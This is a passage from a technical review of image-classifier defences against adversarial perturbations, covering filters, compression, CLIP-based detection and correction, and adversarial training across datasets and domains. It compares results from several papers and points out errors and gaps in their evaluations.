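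The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy with each compressor against ten-step PGD with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the informed attacks.

| Accuracy in % | Clean | Attacker unaware of compression | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 0.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 0.02 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 6.7 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 57.6 | 5.0 |
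| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 49.4 | 12.2 |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 57.4 | 21.1 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 8.6 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 21.2 |

With JPEG compression, the network kept most of its accuracy against the unaware attacker but almost none against the informed one. JPEG also did better than every neural compressor against the unaware attacker, but worse than all but one against the informed attacker. Someone who chose a defence by its results against the unaware attacker would therefore have picked one of the weakest against the informed one.

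The high-realism settings resisted the attack longest, but their accuracy kept falling as it ran for more steps. In a test on 5,000 images, accuracy with high-realism CRDR at 8/255 fell from 24.4% after 10 steps to 10.9% after 50 and 6.5% after 400. At 4/255 it fell from 36.1% to 19.2%. Even the 400-step figures are upper bounds on accuracy under attack.

Räber and colleagues propose that realism helps because realistic images contain fewer of the unnatural artefacts that confuse a classifier, and because the generated detail hides what remains of the perturbation. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the advantage. At 4/255 and 400 steps, CRDR kept 31% of its clean accuracy at high realism and 17% at low realism. The compressor also matters, since the realistic HiFiC did worse under informed attack than MRIC and CRDR did at their low-realism settings.

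They also checked whether realism merely made the attacker's gradients useless, which would give a false impression of robustness. Hyperprior clearly had this problem. One informed attack left its accuracy at about 79% after 400 steps, no better than an attack that followed random noise, but another reduced it to 0.02%. For CRDR, small image changes made the classifier's error vary about as irregularly at high realism as at low realism, so useless gradients probably don't explain the difference between the two settings.

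If the explanation is right, it counts against plain filters. A low-pass filter removes detail and puts nothing in its place, so its output looks less like a natural photograph. Retraining on filtered images would make the network familiar with that output, but the part of the perturbation that passes through the filter would still reach it.

### Three networks and a scaling anomaly

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested whether these defences depend on the network. They compared ResNet50 with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two designs for phones and other small devices. Both use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel of the image or feature map separately before mixing the channels. They used FGSM with an unaware attacker on 500 TinyImageNet images that all three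 networks had classified correctly. These are the recovery rates for four of the six defences under the weakest attack.

| Attacked images recovered, in % | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.2 | 16.3 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian blur, then JPEG | 31.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 pixels | 29.1 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 0.6 |

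Mukta and colleagues conclude that such defences fail on depthwise-separable networks because of the architecture. The EfficientNetB0 results support this most strikingly but are also the least trustworthy. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close an attacked image is to its original, and a higher value means a closer match. It fell from 51 to 20 decibels for ResNet50 as the attack grew stronger, but stayed at 4.56 decibels for EfficientNetB0 at every strength. That value corresponds to a typical difference of 59% of the brightness range, far more than any of the attacks should have caused.

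The paper attributes the constant value to EfficientNetB0's internal input scaling, and excludes the network from the analysis of image quality but keeps its recovery rates. The attacked images may instead have reached the network on the wrong brightness scale. The attack would then appear to succeed almost every time at any strength, and no filter could repair the images. This matches the reported attack success of 99–100% and recovery of almost zero. The match does not prove that such an error occurred, but until it is ruled out, the results are weak evidence about the architecture. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok's EfficientNetB3, a larger network of the same family, did benefit from blur, although they had trained it on blurred images.

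Without EfficientNetB0, the comparison has only one network of each type. ResNet50's lead is largest with rounding to 4 bits, which is not a frequency filter. Its lead is 11 points with Gaussian blur and 4 with JPEG, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The PSNR values also imply that, at the two highest settings, the attacks' perturbations were about twice as large for ResNet50 as for MobileNetV2. This difference makes the size of the recovery gap hard to interpret, though it does not explain why MobileNetV2, which faced the smaller perturbations, recovered less.

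The paper also proposes using the filters to detect attacks by flagging images whose predictions change a lot after filtering. However, in its EfficientNetB0 results, filtering disrupted predictions on clean images and left those on attacked images largely unchanged, so such a detector would mostly flag clean images.

Räber and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of network affects accuracy. When they replaced ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, accuracy with high-realism CRDR under informed attack at 8/255 fell from 21.2% to 14.9%. A test of transfer between datasets therefore has to keep the network design fixed. Otherwise, a difference between networks may look like a difference between datasets.

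### Which benefits could transfer

The evidence that JPEG compression helps against attackers unaware of the defence is strong enough to justify testing it on other datasets. The benefit appeared in both Dziugaite's and Räber's experiments on the ImageNet validation set, which used different networks and attacks. JPEG is useful only where attackers reuse perturbations computed without the defence in mind. Das's results also give some reason to doubt that one quality setting would suit every dataset.

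A plain filter or JPEG compression in front of an ordinary network has given almost no protection against an informed attacker on the source dataset, so there is nothing to transfer. High-realism compression retains enough robust accuracy at 4/255 to make a test on another dataset worthwhile, but a compressor that generates plausible leaves may do less well on tissue or satellite images. Bernhard and colleagues' constraint improved robustness to informed attacks on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10.

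The evidence so far suggests that adding a filter does not help a network that adversarial training has already made robust. Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of eleven leading robust networks, and accuracy fell for all of them.

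## Tests of the same filter on many datasets

The most direct test of transfer is to run one filter on many datasets without changing its settings. Nie and colleagues, who measured CLIP's sensitivity to different frequencies, did this while evaluating their own defence on sixteen datasets, using a plain low-pass filter as one of the baselines.

### A plain low-pass filter on sixteen datasets

The classifier was CLIP ViT-B/16, used without further training. The attack was PGD with ten steps and a limit of 1/255 per pixel. It reduced unfiltered CLIP's average accuracy from 63.6% to 1.0%, so nearly all the accuracy in the "attacked" column below is due to the filter. The last two columns give filtered CLIP's accuracy, first without the attack and then with it, as a share of unfiltered CLIP's accuracy on clean images.

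| Dataset | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter | Attacked, filter | Share kept, clean | Share kept, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 63.9% | 58.1% | 30.5% | 91% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 88.1% | 89.0% | 40.4% | 101% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59.6% | 63.4% | 19.6% | 106% | 33% |
| STL10 (10 classes) | 97.5% | 96.9% | 77.6% | 99% | 80% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 83.5% | 81.3% | 65.6% | 97% | 79% |
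| Caltech-256 (objects) | 83.5% | 82.8% | 66.5% | 99% | 80% |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 88.9% | 79.4% | 41.7% | 89% | 47% |
| Flowers102 (species) | 66.0% | 59.8% | 33.1% | 91% | 50% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 84.8% | 79.6% | 38.6% | 94% | 46% |
| Stanford Cars (models) | 65.2% | 54.0% | 16.9% | 83% | 26% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 63.6% | 59.2% | 31.3% | 93% | 49% |
| Country211 (country of photo) | 17.0% | 14.7% | 2.5% | 86% | 15% |
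| FGVC Aircraft (models) | 23.1% | 17.8% | 7.2% | 77% | 31% |
| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 42.9% | 41.6% | 4.9% | 97% | 11% |
| DTD (textures) | 42.3% | 40.5% | 26.7% | 96% | 63% |
| PCAM (tissue, 2 classes) | 48.4% | 48.6% | 48.4% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports 56.7% as the filter's average clean accuracy, but the sixteen scores average 60.4%. The filter therefore lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points on average, not 6.9.

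The PCAM result is uninformative, although it looks like the filter's greatest success. PCAM's images show lymph-node tissue with or without a tumour, in about equal numbers, so guessing scores about 50%. CLIP scored 48.4% before any attack, 7.4% after the attack, and 48.4% again with the filter. The filter did undo the attack's effect, but the predictions it restored were no better than guesses. PCAM is the only medical dataset of the sixteen, so this benchmark has no usable result for medical images.

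The filter lowered accuracy on unattacked images in thirteen of the sixteen datasets. The losses were largest where the classes differ in small details, at 11.2 points on car models and 9.5 on pet breeds. Accuracy on aircraft fell by 5.3 points, which was almost a quarter of CLIP's accuracy there. Accuracy on DTD, the texture dataset, fell by only 1.8 points, which is surprising given how badly filtering hurt the fabrics in the two-band model. This may be because DTD's classes are descriptions such as "striped" and "dotted", many of which fit fairly coarse patterns. CLIP also misclassified more than half of these images before filtering, so it may never have used their fine detail.

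On CIFAR-100 the filter raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points. A defence called TTC, which alters images without blurring them, raised it by 3.5 points, so the gain is not specific to filtering.

Against the attack, the filter helped on all fifteen informative datasets, but by very different amounts, from 2.5 points on Country211 to 72.8 on STL10. Whether that justifies its cost depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction q of incoming images is attacked, the filter raises overall accuracy when

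q > loss / (loss + gain)

where the loss is the drop in clean accuracy and the gain is the rise in accuracy under attack. This gives a break-even point of about 1% of images on STL10, 16% on ImageNet, 40% on Stanford Cars and 48% on Country211. Few systems would face attacks on two images in five, so an engineer could reasonably use the filter for STL10 and reject it for cars.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much protection the filter gives. The two shares in the table have a rank correlation of only 0.40 across the fifteen datasets. EuroSAT, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for most of the mismatch. On each, the filter kept at least 97% of clean accuracy, but only 11% to 46% remained under attack. Without these three, the correlation rises to 0.87.

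Those three datasets also have the smallest images, 32 or 64 pixels wide, which must be enlarged to fit CLIP's 224-pixel input. As the conversion between image sizes showed, an enlarged image may have almost no content above the cutoff, so unchanged clean accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence that the filter transfers. Image size is a plausible explanation for the mismatch, but the evidence for it is only suggestive because the three datasets were left out after their results were seen.

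CIFAR-10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes, but under attack the filter kept 46% of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80% on STL10. STL10's images come from a different collection and are 96 pixels wide, three times as wide as CIFAR-10's. A dataset's classes are therefore not enough to predict how well the filter will preserve accuracy on it.

### The missing cutoff

The paper does not state the filter's cutoff, only that every baseline ran with its original settings. This filter has no single original setting. It comes from Ziyadinov and Tereshonok's *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, which tuned the size of a Gaussian blur separately for each combination of network and dataset, and never for CLIP.

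Those sizes cannot be converted directly into a cutoff for CLIP, because it is unclear how Ziyadinov and Tereshonok measured them. If the sizes are standard deviations, CLIP would be unlikely to keep 58.1% accuracy on ImageNet under that much blur, especially without training on blurred images. The blur in the sixteen-dataset test was probably much milder.

"Original settings" probably means the blur was the same on every dataset, but the paper does not confirm this. No one tuned the filter for CLIP on one of these datasets before testing it on the others. The results show how a borrowed setting performs on sixteen target datasets, and a different cutoff might work better for EuroSAT or cars.

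ImageNet can serve as the missing source dataset. An engineer who tested the filter only on ImageNet would find that it keeps 48% of CLIP's accuracy under attack, but on the other informative datasets it keeps from 11% to 80%.

### Stronger attacks and other CLIP models

The paper gives averages for four groups of datasets at a limit of 4/255. The general group contains the datasets in the first six rows of the table above. The fine-grained group covers pets, flowers, food and cars, the scene group contains SUN397 and Country211, and the specialised group contains the datasets in the last four rows.

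| Accuracy with the filter, in % | Clean | PGD, 1/255, 10 steps | PGD, 4/255, 50 steps | "AutoAttack", 4/255, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 78.6 | 50.0 | 37.4 | 30.8 |
| Fine-grained | 68.2 | 32.6 | 11.3 | 8.2 |
| Scenes | 37.0 | 16.9 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Specialised | 37.1 | 21.8 | 18.6 | 16.7 |

Weighted by the number of datasets, average accuracy under attack falls from 34.5% in the weakest test to 18.6% in the strongest. The attack budget and the number of steps changed together, so the fall can't be attributed to the budget alone. The "AutoAttack" here is only one of the attacks in that suite, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The specialised group seems to hold up best, but PCAM may raise its average. If PCAM's accuracy stayed near 48% in the strongest test, the other three datasets in the group averaged about 6%.

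The same filter protected some versions of CLIP much more than others. The number in each model's name is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts the image into, and L models are larger than B models. The averages below are calculated from the sixteen individual scores.

| Accuracy in % | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter | Attacked, filter | ImageNet attacked, filter | EuroSAT attacked, filter |
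|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 24.7 | 17.4 | 1.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 4.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 48.4 | 43.2 | 19.0 |

Accuracy under attack nearly doubled from the smallest model to the largest. Patch width and network size changed together, so either could explain the increase. The order of the datasets changed much less. With all three models, STL10 had the highest accuracy under attack, and Country211, EuroSAT, aircraft and cars had the four lowest. The datasets evidently differ in how well this filter protects them, but the protection measured with one network is a poor estimate for another.

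### A second paper with the same figures

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests another defence on the same sixteen datasets and lists the same low-pass filter as a baseline. All its clean and attacked figures for the filter are identical to Nie's, as are the group averages at 4/255 and the incorrect clean average of 56.7%. These figures are therefore probably not independent confirmation of Nie's results.

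The two papers' results match to the last decimal on every dataset and contain the same arithmetic error, which would not happen if the runs were independent. The papers also share four authors. Wang and colleagues evidently reused the earlier results, which is a normal way to save computation, so the sixteen-dataset test of the filter has been run only once.

### Filtering as a check

Nie and colleagues' own defence, CSR, also uses a low-pass filter with a fixed cutoff, but usually classifies the unblurred image. It first makes a blurred copy of each incoming image. CLIP then turns both versions into embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent images, and CSR computes the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity is at least 0.85, CLIP classifies the original image as usual.

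The reasoning is that blurring barely changes how CLIP represents an ordinary photograph but removes the fine detail that an attack depends on. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, filtering changed the embeddings of images with random noise of up to 4/255 only slightly more than those of clean images, but it sharply changed the embeddings of images with adversarial perturbations of only 1/255.

If the similarity is below 0.85, the defence corrects the image. It looks for a small change δ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

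sim(f(x + δ), f(x_low)) − sim(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term pulls the image's embedding towards that of the blurred copy. The second pushes it away from the embedding of the image as received, which the attacker has presumably corrupted. The defence takes three gradient steps of 2/255, keeps the total change within 4/255 per pixel, and passes on the best candidate it has evaluated. It in effect runs a small attack in reverse, without retraining CLIP.

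The filter's radius was 40 and the threshold was 0.85 on all sixteen datasets. The radius probably means 40 cycles per image, or about 0.18 cycles per pixel for images 224 pixels wide. The filter is Gaussian, so the exact cutoff depends on how the radius is defined. If 40 is the standard deviation of the mask, the amplitude falls to half at about 47 cycles per image.

| Accuracy in % at 1/255 | Clean, plain filter | Clean, CSR | Attacked, plain filter | Attacked, CSR |
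|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.1 | 62.5 | 30.5 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 87.2 | 40.4 | 75.0 |
| STL10 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 54.0 | 62.7 | 16.9 | 60.9 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 17.8 | 22.7 | 7.2 | 31.2 |
| EuroSAT | 41.6 | 42.9 | 4.9 | 40.4 |
| Average of all sixteen | 60.4 | 62.9 | 34.5 | 58.1 |

The defence keeps far more accuracy under attack than the plain filter, and its average clean accuracy is only 0.7 points below that of undefended CLIP. At 4/255, against the strongest attack in the group table, it scores 66.4% on the general datasets, 60.3% on the fine-grained ones, 34.2% on scenes and 32.6% on the specialised ones.

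A fixed radius is less risky in CSR than in a plain filter. A plain filter removes fine detail from every image, so a cutoff that is too low for cars makes cars harder to recognise. CSR classifies images that pass its check in full detail, and even flagged images keep most of their detail, because the correction changes each pixel by at most 4/255.

Nie and colleagues tested each of the two terms in the correction, Contrastive Spectral Rectification, on its own. The terms contribute very differently from what the name might suggest, and it is useful to compare the results with those of the plain filter.

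| Accuracy in % under attack at 1/255 | Plain filter | Pull towards blurred copy only | Push away from attacked embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 50.0 | 51.6 | 44.7 | 69.8 |
| Fine-grained | 32.6 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 65.3 |
| Scenes | 16.9 | 20.2 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| Specialised | 21.8 | 23.3 | 30.3 | 40.3 |

Pulling the image towards its blurred copy achieves little more than classifying a blurred image, although the two filters' cutoffs may differ. Most of CSR's advantage over the plain filter appears only when CSR also pushes the image away from the attacked embedding, which involves no filtering. The good results on sixteen datasets are therefore only partial evidence that a fixed cutoff transfers.

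*Backdoor as Probe* supports this reading, since its defence uses no frequency filter. It edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong response that clean images do not, then corrects the images whose response exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues measured the typical effect of an attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and used the same threshold for every dataset. Average accuracy was 52.3% under attack and 61.1% on clean images. Accuracy under attack was 42.0% on EuroSAT and 56.4% on cars. A defence that detects and corrects attacked images can evidently transfer from ImageNet to other datasets without a frequency cutoff.

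### How sensitive the fixed settings are

Nie and colleagues varied the radius from 10 to 50 on ImageNet, Flowers102, SUN397 and PCAM. A radius of 10 gave noticeably less protection. They think this is because the blurred copy had lost too much information to guide the correction. Clean accuracy changed little.

Accuracy also changed little with the threshold. With the radius at 40, raising the threshold from 0.78 to 0.86 lowered clean accuracy from 63.7% to 62.5%, while accuracy under an attack of 2/255 stayed between 64.1% and 65.2%. At the standard settings, the similarity score separated clean from attacked images with an area under the curve above 0.95 on all 15 datasets tested for this, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

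These tests make it unlikely that the results depend on one lucky setting. But the radius test used four of the benchmark's own datasets, and PCAM's chance-level scores provide little evidence about which radius works well. A strict test of transfer would require choosing 40 and 0.85 on one dataset before looking at the rest, and the paper does not say that the authors did this.

On small images, the check probably works only against attackers who can perturb the image after it is enlarged. A filter with a radius of 40 removes almost none of the original content of an enlarged CIFAR-10 image. Yet CSR raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 0.5% to 75.0%, which is very unlikely unless the perturbation contained higher frequencies. The attacker must therefore have perturbed the enlarged image. If an attacker could alter only the 32-pixel original, the check would have much less to detect.

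The defence fails almost completely when an attack does not rely on fine detail. Against the attack that adjusts the colours of the whole image, accuracy on ImageNet was 3.7%, hardly better than without a defence, because the blurred copy has the same misleading colours. An attack confined to a 32-by-32-pixel patch in one corner was much less successful, leaving accuracy at 57.3%.

### Attackers who know the defence

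Nie and colleagues do not report any attack computed with knowledge of the filter or of CSR. Their results also suggest that they computed the perturbations on ordinary CLIP and reused them against every defence. TeCoA, a baseline made by fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images, classified 5.2% of clean aircraft images correctly and 7.9% of attacked ones, and an attack computed on TeCoA itself would not have raised its accuracy by half.

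CSR was also more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones for aircraft (31.2% against 22.7%), Country211 (22.9% against 16.6%) and SUN397 (66.3% against 63.0%). A worst-case attack could not produce this result, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Robust accuracy on aircraft against an informed attacker can therefore be at most 22.7%.

Nie and colleagues suggest that the defence exploits information in the perturbation about the boundary between classes. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the direction that leads away from the correct class, so when the defence pushes the image back, the image moves towards the correct class, even if CLIP had misclassified the clean image.

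Their tests with other attack goals fit this explanation. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR scored about 60% against attacks that push the image away from the text for its correct class. It scored 48% to 50% against attacks that ignore the label and distort the embedding, and 45% to 47% against attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class.

An attacker who knows how CSR works has at least two options. The first is to add a term to the attack that keeps the similarity above 0.85, so that the image skips the correction. The perturbation would then have to affect the blurred and unblurred versions in much the same way, so it would need to be mainly low-frequency. CLIP resists low-frequency perturbations fairly well within a small per-pixel budget, so this restriction would probably weaken the attack. The second option is to let CSR flag the image and compute gradients through the three correction steps.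 Neither option has been tested, so 58.1% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true figure could be much lower.

*Backdoor as Probe* does include a test of the first kind on its own defence. The attacker maximises

classification loss − β · max(0, response − threshold)

so a larger β puts more effort into avoiding detection. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 39.6% at β = 0 to 34.0% at 0.01 and 27.2% at 0.1. At β = 1 it rose again to 34.7%, because the attacker was then giving up too much damage in order to stay hidden. Even this attack took only ten steps at 1/255 and did not account for the correction, so 27.2% is an upper bound as well. It nevertheless removed almost a third of the defence's accuracy. The transformations that Athalye and colleagues attacked with full knowledge had lost all of theirs.

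### A separate cutoff for each image

Another way to handle differences between datasets is to vary the cutoff. *DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) assumes that the defender has a trained network but none of its training data, and so cannot tune a filter on the source dataset. A detector first flags suspicious images, and the defence then chooses a low-pass radius separately for each one.

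The choice balances two scores. The first is the structural similarity between the filtered image and the attacked one, a standard measure of how alike two images look. The second estimates how much of the perturbation has passed through the filter. The network classifies the filtered image ten times with dropout switched on, which disables some of its units at random. The score is the share of those ten labels that match the label of the unfiltered attacked image. If many of them match that wrong label, the perturbation has probably survived.

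The defence starts with a filter radius of 2 and widens it in steps of 2, up to 16, as long as similarity exceeds the contamination score. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last radius that passed. For example, if similarity is 0.6 at radius 6 and three of the ten labels match the wrong one, but at radius 8 similarity is 0.7 and nine match, the defence uses radius 6.

Nayak and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which has 28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, assuming the detector makes no mistakes. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2, or 51/255, on Fashion-MNIST.

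| Accuracy in % | Clean | Attacked, no filter | Random radius | Chosen radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 40.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.1 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 42.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16 | 91.8 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 38.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 90.3 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 35.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-34 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 35.8 |

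One selection rule worked on two quite different datasets and three networks, without labels from either dataset. Choosing the radius mattered more on Fashion-MNIST, where a random radius left accuracy at about chance.

However, the results don't include a comparison with the best fixed radius, which is needed to show that the cutoff should vary between images. A random radius gives, on average, the mean accuracy of the eight fixed radii, so the best of them must do at least that well. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best fixed radius would score at least 24.8% and might come close to 40%. The results show only that some radii are much better than others.

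Nayak and colleagues trained the detector on attacked TinyImageNet images and adapted it to each target dataset using unlabelled images. With this detector, ResNet-18 scored 37.4% under attack on CIFAR-10 and lost only 0.02 points of clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 24.7% under attack. A perfect detector would have raised this to 35.8%, but the trained one caught only 73% of the attacked images, compared with 91% on CIFAR-10. The detector was therefore the part of the method that transferred less well.

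The attacks in these tests targeted the undefended network. Nayak and colleagues compare their 37.4% with scores of 38.5% to 54.4% for five defences that require the training data, but such defences are normally tested by attacking the defended network itself. An attacker who knew the selection rule could also exploit it, for instance with a perturbation whose filtered versions receive several different wrong labels. The contamination score would then be low, and the filter would let more of the perturbation through.

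### Learning the balance of frequencies

A network can also learn how to weight frequencies instead of relying on a fixed cutoff. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023), Bu, Huang and Cui argue that a low-pass filter on the input permanently discards useful information, and that its cutoff has to be refitted for datasets with different frequency content. They instead use a module inside the network that separates features into low and high frequencies and learns how much weight to give each during adversarial training.

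With this approach, an engineer would transfer the method and retrain it on each dataset, so the learned balance can differ between datasets. The weight penalty in the two-band model worked on both vehicles and fabrics for a similar reason. But the approach requires labelled training images from the target dataset and enough computation for adversarial training.

Adapting a filter to each dataset may not be enough, and each image may need its own. Lin and colleagues' work on recognising people across camera collections comes closest to comparing the two approaches, and it found that separate masks for each image did better than one shared mask. But those filters acted on features and were not tested against attacks, so the result concerns accuracy under domain shift and may not hold for protection against attacks.

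### Other differences between the datasets

The sixteen datasets differ in much more than their frequency content. Image size is the easiest difference to remove. An experimenter could shrink the STL10 images to 32 pixels and run the filter again. If protection fell to the level seen on CIFAR-10, size would explain most of the gap between the two datasets. Nie and colleagues did not try this, though Maiya and colleagues shrank images when comparing the sensitivity of networks trained on different datasets.

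Task difficulty also matters. A filter lets part of the perturbation through, and this is more likely to change the predicted label when the image is close to another class. Two car models may differ much less in CLIP's representation than a ship and a horse do. Across the fifteen informative datasets, CLIP's clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.50 with the share of accuracy that the plain filter keeps under attack, but there are large exceptions. CLIP classified 88.9% of pet images correctly and only 42.3% of texture images, yet the filter preserved a smaller share of accuracy on pets. The number of classes does not explain the differences, since EuroSAT has only ten and had the worst result.

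Using a single pretrained model helps the comparison by keeping the network constant, but it limits the conclusion. CLIP's training images probably include many photographs of pets and food and far fewer satellite pictures. The poor result on EuroSAT could therefore be due to CLIP's limited training on such images, their frequency content, or both. A network trained on satellite images might rely on different frequencies, so the same filter might protect it better or worse.

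Finally, testing against an attacker who does not know about the filter affects the comparison between datasets as well as the overall level of protection. The plain filter's score on each dataset depends partly on how much of the original perturbation lay above the cutoff. An attacker who knew about the filter would concentrate on the frequencies below the cutoff, and accuracy would then depend on how sensitive CLIP is to those frequencies in each dataset's images. This could completely change the order of the datasets, so even the finding that STL10 is easier to protect than EuroSAT holds only for attacks that ignore the filter.

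## How adversarial training carries over to new domains

A plain low-pass filter kept most of CLIP's accuracy under attack on some datasets and almost none on others. This unevenness is a particular weakness of filters only if other defences transfer more evenly. Adversarial training is the obvious comparison because networks trained this way have substantial accuracy against informed attackers, at least on images like those in the training data.

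### Attacks on an unseen domain

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, used datasets with several domains, such as the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of PACS. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on all domains but one and selected the final version of each network using only images from those domains. They then measured accuracy on the remaining domain, with and without AutoAttack at 2/255. The attack had full access to the network being tested.

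They compared two forms of adversarial training. The first, labelled PGD, gives equal weight to the error on the original images and the error on copies attacked with five steps of PGD. The second, TRADES, minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x + δ))

where L is the classification loss, f(x) is the network's output, β is 3, and the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. The second term penalises the network for classifying an image and its attacked copy differently, much as Bernhard's constraint did with a low-pass filtered copy.

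The table gives the results for PGD training. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife camera pictures of ten classes, taken in four places. The models for Camelyon17 were trained on data from four hospitals and tested on data from a fifth.

| PGD training, in % | Source, clean | Source, attacked | Target, clean | Target, attacked | Attacked ÷ clean, source | Attacked ÷ clean, target |
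|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 56.7 | 82 | 75 |
| Office-Home | 72.0 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 34.0 | 73 | 65 |
| VLCS | 79.7 | 58.8 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 74 | 68 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 4.0 | 74 | 14 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3 | 83.3 | 91.4 | 61.0 | 87 | 67 |

Networks without adversarial training scored at most 1.6% under attack on source images and 0.3% on target images.

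Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. The drop in robust accuracy alone is a poor test of this because the network recognises fewer images in a new domain, and the attack may also succeed on more of the images it does recognise. The last two columns separate these two losses. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network also classifies it correctly without the attack, so robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy is the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

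On PACS, robust accuracy fell by 19.3 points. It would have fallen by about 14 points even if the surviving share had stayed at 82%, so lost protection accounts for only about 5 points of the drop. The same split is 14 and 4 points on Office-Home, and 8 and 4 on VLCS. The paper's conclusion holds well for these three datasets.

The protection from adversarial training does not carry over to TerraIncognita, where only one in seven correct answers survived the attack. This could not be predicted from the source results, which were almost the same as on Office-Home. TRADES did a little better, but the share of its correct answers that survived still fell from 84% to 22%. The fall may not be entirely a loss of protection, because some of the correct answers on the new cameras may have been lucky guesses, which a tiny perturbation can overturn.

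Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy on the new cameras, from 44.1% to 27.5%, and raised accuracy under attack by only 4 points. By the same break-even calculation as for the filter, it would improve overall accuracy only if attackers altered more than 81% of the images. On the unseen domains of PACS, the threshold is 8%.

### Tissue from another hospital

On Camelyon17, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy at the new hospital by only 2 points and raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 61%. Alhamoud and colleagues reasonably call this promising, but accuracy under attack was still 22 points lower at the new hospital than at the old ones. The drop in clean accuracy between them, from 95% to 91%, explains only about 3 of those points. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would therefore miss most of the problem, just as clean accuracy on EuroSAT did not reveal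 the filter's failure under attack.

The team also tested certified robustness, which is a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. They used randomised smoothing, in which the program classifies many copies of an image with different Gaussian noise added and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the label cannot change under any perturbation of Euclidean length up to

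R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise. For example, with σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.32. No stronger attack can reduce this figure later, as has happened to so many measurements of robust accuracy, although sampling leaves a small chance of error.

By two quite different measures, protection carried over less well between hospitals (Camelyon17) than between photographs and drawings (PACS). The average certified radius fell by only about 6% in the unseen domain on PACS, but by about four times as much at the new hospital. The share surviving AutoAttack fell by 8% of its value on PACS and by 24% on Camelyon17.

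### Visual similarity as a predictor

It would be useful to predict the loss of protection from the images alone. Alhamoud and colleagues tried this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of how different two sets of images look. A pretrained network called Inception turns every image into a list of features. If the features of the two sets have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, then

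FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same means and covariances have a distance of zero.

FID did not predict how well certified robustness carried over. Among the four PACS domains, photographs were the furthest from the others, with an FID of 34.3, yet robustness transferred best to them. For shifts in an object's position, the average certified radius was slightly larger on photographs than on the source domains. R-FID, a variant meant to be less sensitive to small image changes, predicted transfer no better.

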